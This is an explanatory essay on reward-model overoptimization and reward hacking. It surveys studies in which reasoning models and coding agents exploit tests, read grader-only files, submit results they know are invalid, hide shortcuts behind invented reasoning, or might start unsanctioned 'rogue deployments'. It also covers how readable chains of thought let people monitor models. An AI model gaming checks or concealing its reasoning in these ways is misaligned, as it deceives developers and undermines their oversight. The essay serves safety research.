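A planner's score can mislead it even if the planner isn't extremely capable. Developers often can't score a chatbot's answers directly, so they train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a search relies too heavily on such a model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as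 the truth. They used its judgements to train "proxy" reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a proxy selected the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-n selection.

As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy rated them more and more highly. The gold score R, measured from the model's average answer, followed

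R = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The logarithm is natural, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes. α is how quickly true quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The table shows an example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers compared (n) | d | True score (R) |
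|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and searching through 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Searching against proxies trained on more data gave higher true scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more against the same proxy, so the decline in true score depended more on the proxy's quality and the amount of search than on the model's size.

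Simple random errors in the proxy would not cause a decline. Suppose true quality and the proxy's errors both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores four points above average is then expected to be two points better than average, and one that scores eight points above is expected to be four points better. Half of the apparent gain is error, but more search never lowers the expected quality. The decline probably begins when the search reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

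More human feedback lets developers search harder before this happens. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons for training the proxies. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is d². In best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1. Ten times as many candidate answers are therefore worth comparing only with roughly ten times as much feedback. Beyond that point, a developer risks over-optimising.

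Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so these experiments show that search can over-optimise without reinforcement learning. They also involve no scheming. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could do so.

### Reasoning models and flawed tests

A coding agent is usually scored, imperfectly, by a test suite that it may be able to read or change. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run of one research task. Such behaviour was over 43 times as common on one group of tasks as on another. In the first group, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which may have drawn its attention to the weaknesses. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

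In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of self-contained problems. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's models improved less.

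These tasks had no honest solution, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. But *EvilGenie* (2025) also found some reward hacking on problems models could have solved honestly. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents counted as reward hacking. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Asking them to pay attention to validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

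*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the best comparison at equal ability. Thaman gave 13 models long tasks, such as searching through logs or making a program faster. Every task could be solved honestly, but the files also contained shortcuts, such as data meant only for the grader. Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, so a run could be both correct and dishonest. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

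| Model | Tasks completed | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 completed almost the same share of tasks, but o3 took a shortcut on more than one in nine, while Opus 4.5 took none. The samples were small enough that the true rate for Opus 4.5 could be as high as about 1.3%, which is still far below o3's. Ability evidently doesn't determine how often a model cheats.

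All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but needed about twice as many steps to complete honestly. Cheating also rose sharply when a series of tasks reached its fifth step, the first one whose result the models couldn't check for themselves. Better protection of the grading files and stricter checks cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on the share of tasks completed.

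METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a more serious possibility than taking a shortcut in a programming test. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR assessed whole systems and didn't separate the effect of search from that of training.

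### Can people read the plan?

Search may also make a system safer, because much of it happens in writing. A model that needs thousands of tokens to work out a plan leaves a record that a person or another model can read, whereas an equally able model that answered at once would not. In late 2025, models probably still had to write out long plans, since Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 could reliably solve only short mathematics problems without written reasoning.

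Thaman checked how often models with visible chains of thought revealed a shortcut in their written reasoning. In 72% of cases, the model explicitly gave its reasons for taking the shortcut. It usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so someone looking only for signs of malice could have missed it. Thaman also cites Anthropic research showing that models can rely on hints without mentioning them in their reasoning.

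If every shortcut independently had a 72% chance of leaving an explanation, the chance that five in a row left none would be only 0.2% (0.28⁵). Reading the reasoning would then be a good way to discover that a model habitually cheats, but a much less reliable way to stop a single harmful act. The estimate is too optimistic if certain kinds of shortcut consistently go unexplained. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies such cases, in which the chain of thought completely hides the shortcut behind plausible but invented reasoning.

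Cheating also seems to get harder to detect as the work becomes more realistic. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of runs that had cheated, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on self-contained problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects.

Training could make written reasoning more or less useful as evidence. In January 2025, Kidd suggested in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would mostly be "process-based", rewarding good steps, rather than "outcome-based", rewarding only the result. Kidd considered process-based training inherently safer, as long as people could read the steps. Kidd later retracted this, crediting a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, and concluded that more reinforcement learning on chains of thought would be bad for safety. DeepSeek's early reasoning model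 supports the retraction, since its training was almost entirely outcome-based.

A comment on Kidd's post explains why neither kind of reward is entirely safe. It says written reasoning should be both faithful, meaning that it really produces the answer, and legible, meaning that people can understand it. Rewarding outcomes makes reasoning more faithful by encouraging the model to use what it writes, but less legible by letting the model develop strategies that people don't recognise. Rewarding steps that look good encourages the model to write such steps whether or not it uses them. Combining the two may be worse than rewarding outcomes alone, because the model is then rewarded both for finding an effective strategy and for disguising it. A developer who trains a model to write reassuring reasoning could therefore destroy some of the evidence that would reveal a problem.

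Cost may have a similar effect. Companies pay for every token, so they have a reason to train models to write less. Another commenter expected models to start packing a lot of meaning into short, cryptic expressions. Models may also stop using words for some of their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already appears to have done. Kidd was concerned about Coconut, a method from Meta in which a model passes on its intermediate results as numbers instead of text. Such a system would still search, but it would lose the main safety advantage of searching in text.

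### How much is due to search, and how much to training?

Reasoning models differ from earlier chatbots in two ways that could each lead to cheating. They search more while they run, and their developers have trained them to get results. The clearest evidence that points to the training comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both started from the same pre-trained model, but R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, took shortcuts 13.9% of the time, while V3 took them 0.6% of the time. The gap was similar in all four kinds of task.

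*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes an explanation. If training rewards only a matching final answer, a model that guesses and checks will sometimes earn the reward, while one that admits it can't solve the problem never will. The reward doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by chance. The paper did not test this conjecture by training models in different ways.

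The DeepSeek comparison can't settle the question either, because the two models were trained entirely differently after pre-training. R1-Zero also writes much longer chains of thought than V3, so the models differ in the amount of search as well as in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the result suggestive.

In principle, search could turn a slight tendency to cheat into a serious problem without changing the model at all. Suppose each attempt at a task has a probability p of passing honestly and h of passing through a shortcut, and the search stops at the first attempt that passes. After up to n independent attempts, the chance that it has ended with a shortcut is

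h/(p + h) · (1 − (1 − p − h)ⁿ)

Suppose a system keeps trying a task until an attempt passes a check, and each attempt has a 1% chance of passing by cheating. If the task is easy, and each attempt has a 50% chance of solving it properly, the chance that the system ends up cheating never rises above 2%, however many attempts it gets. If the task is hard, and the chance of solving it properly is only 0.1%, the chance of cheating is 1% with one attempt but 61% with a hundred. This may be partly why models cheat more on harder tasks.

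In practice, extra attempts have had a much smaller effect. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten solutions and told them which tests had failed, cheating on one set of impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Ten independent attempts would have raised it to 98%. A model that didn't cheat on its first attempt at a task usually didn't cheat later either, so cheating must depend mostly on the model and the task rather than on chance.

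Researchers have also compared the same model with and without a chain of thought. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) took models trained on data containing some examples of reward hacking and measured the internal activity that accompanies such behaviour. Asking for written reasoning increased this activity in Llama and Falcon models, but had a weaker or opposite effect in Qwen models. The experiment isolates the effect of reasoning at run time better than the DeepSeek comparison does, but the internal activity it measures may not lead to actual cheating.

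On this evidence, cheating comes more from training than from search at run time. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often. Thaman attributes the newest Claude models' low cheating rates to broader training for helpfulness and safety, of which reinforcement learning was only one part. Even so, both Claude 4.5 models began to take shortcuts when the tasks got harder.

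Instructions can matter as much as training. On one set of impossible problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. With the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The strict instructions also helped less on larger software projects, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for a person's help lowered that rate to 9%.
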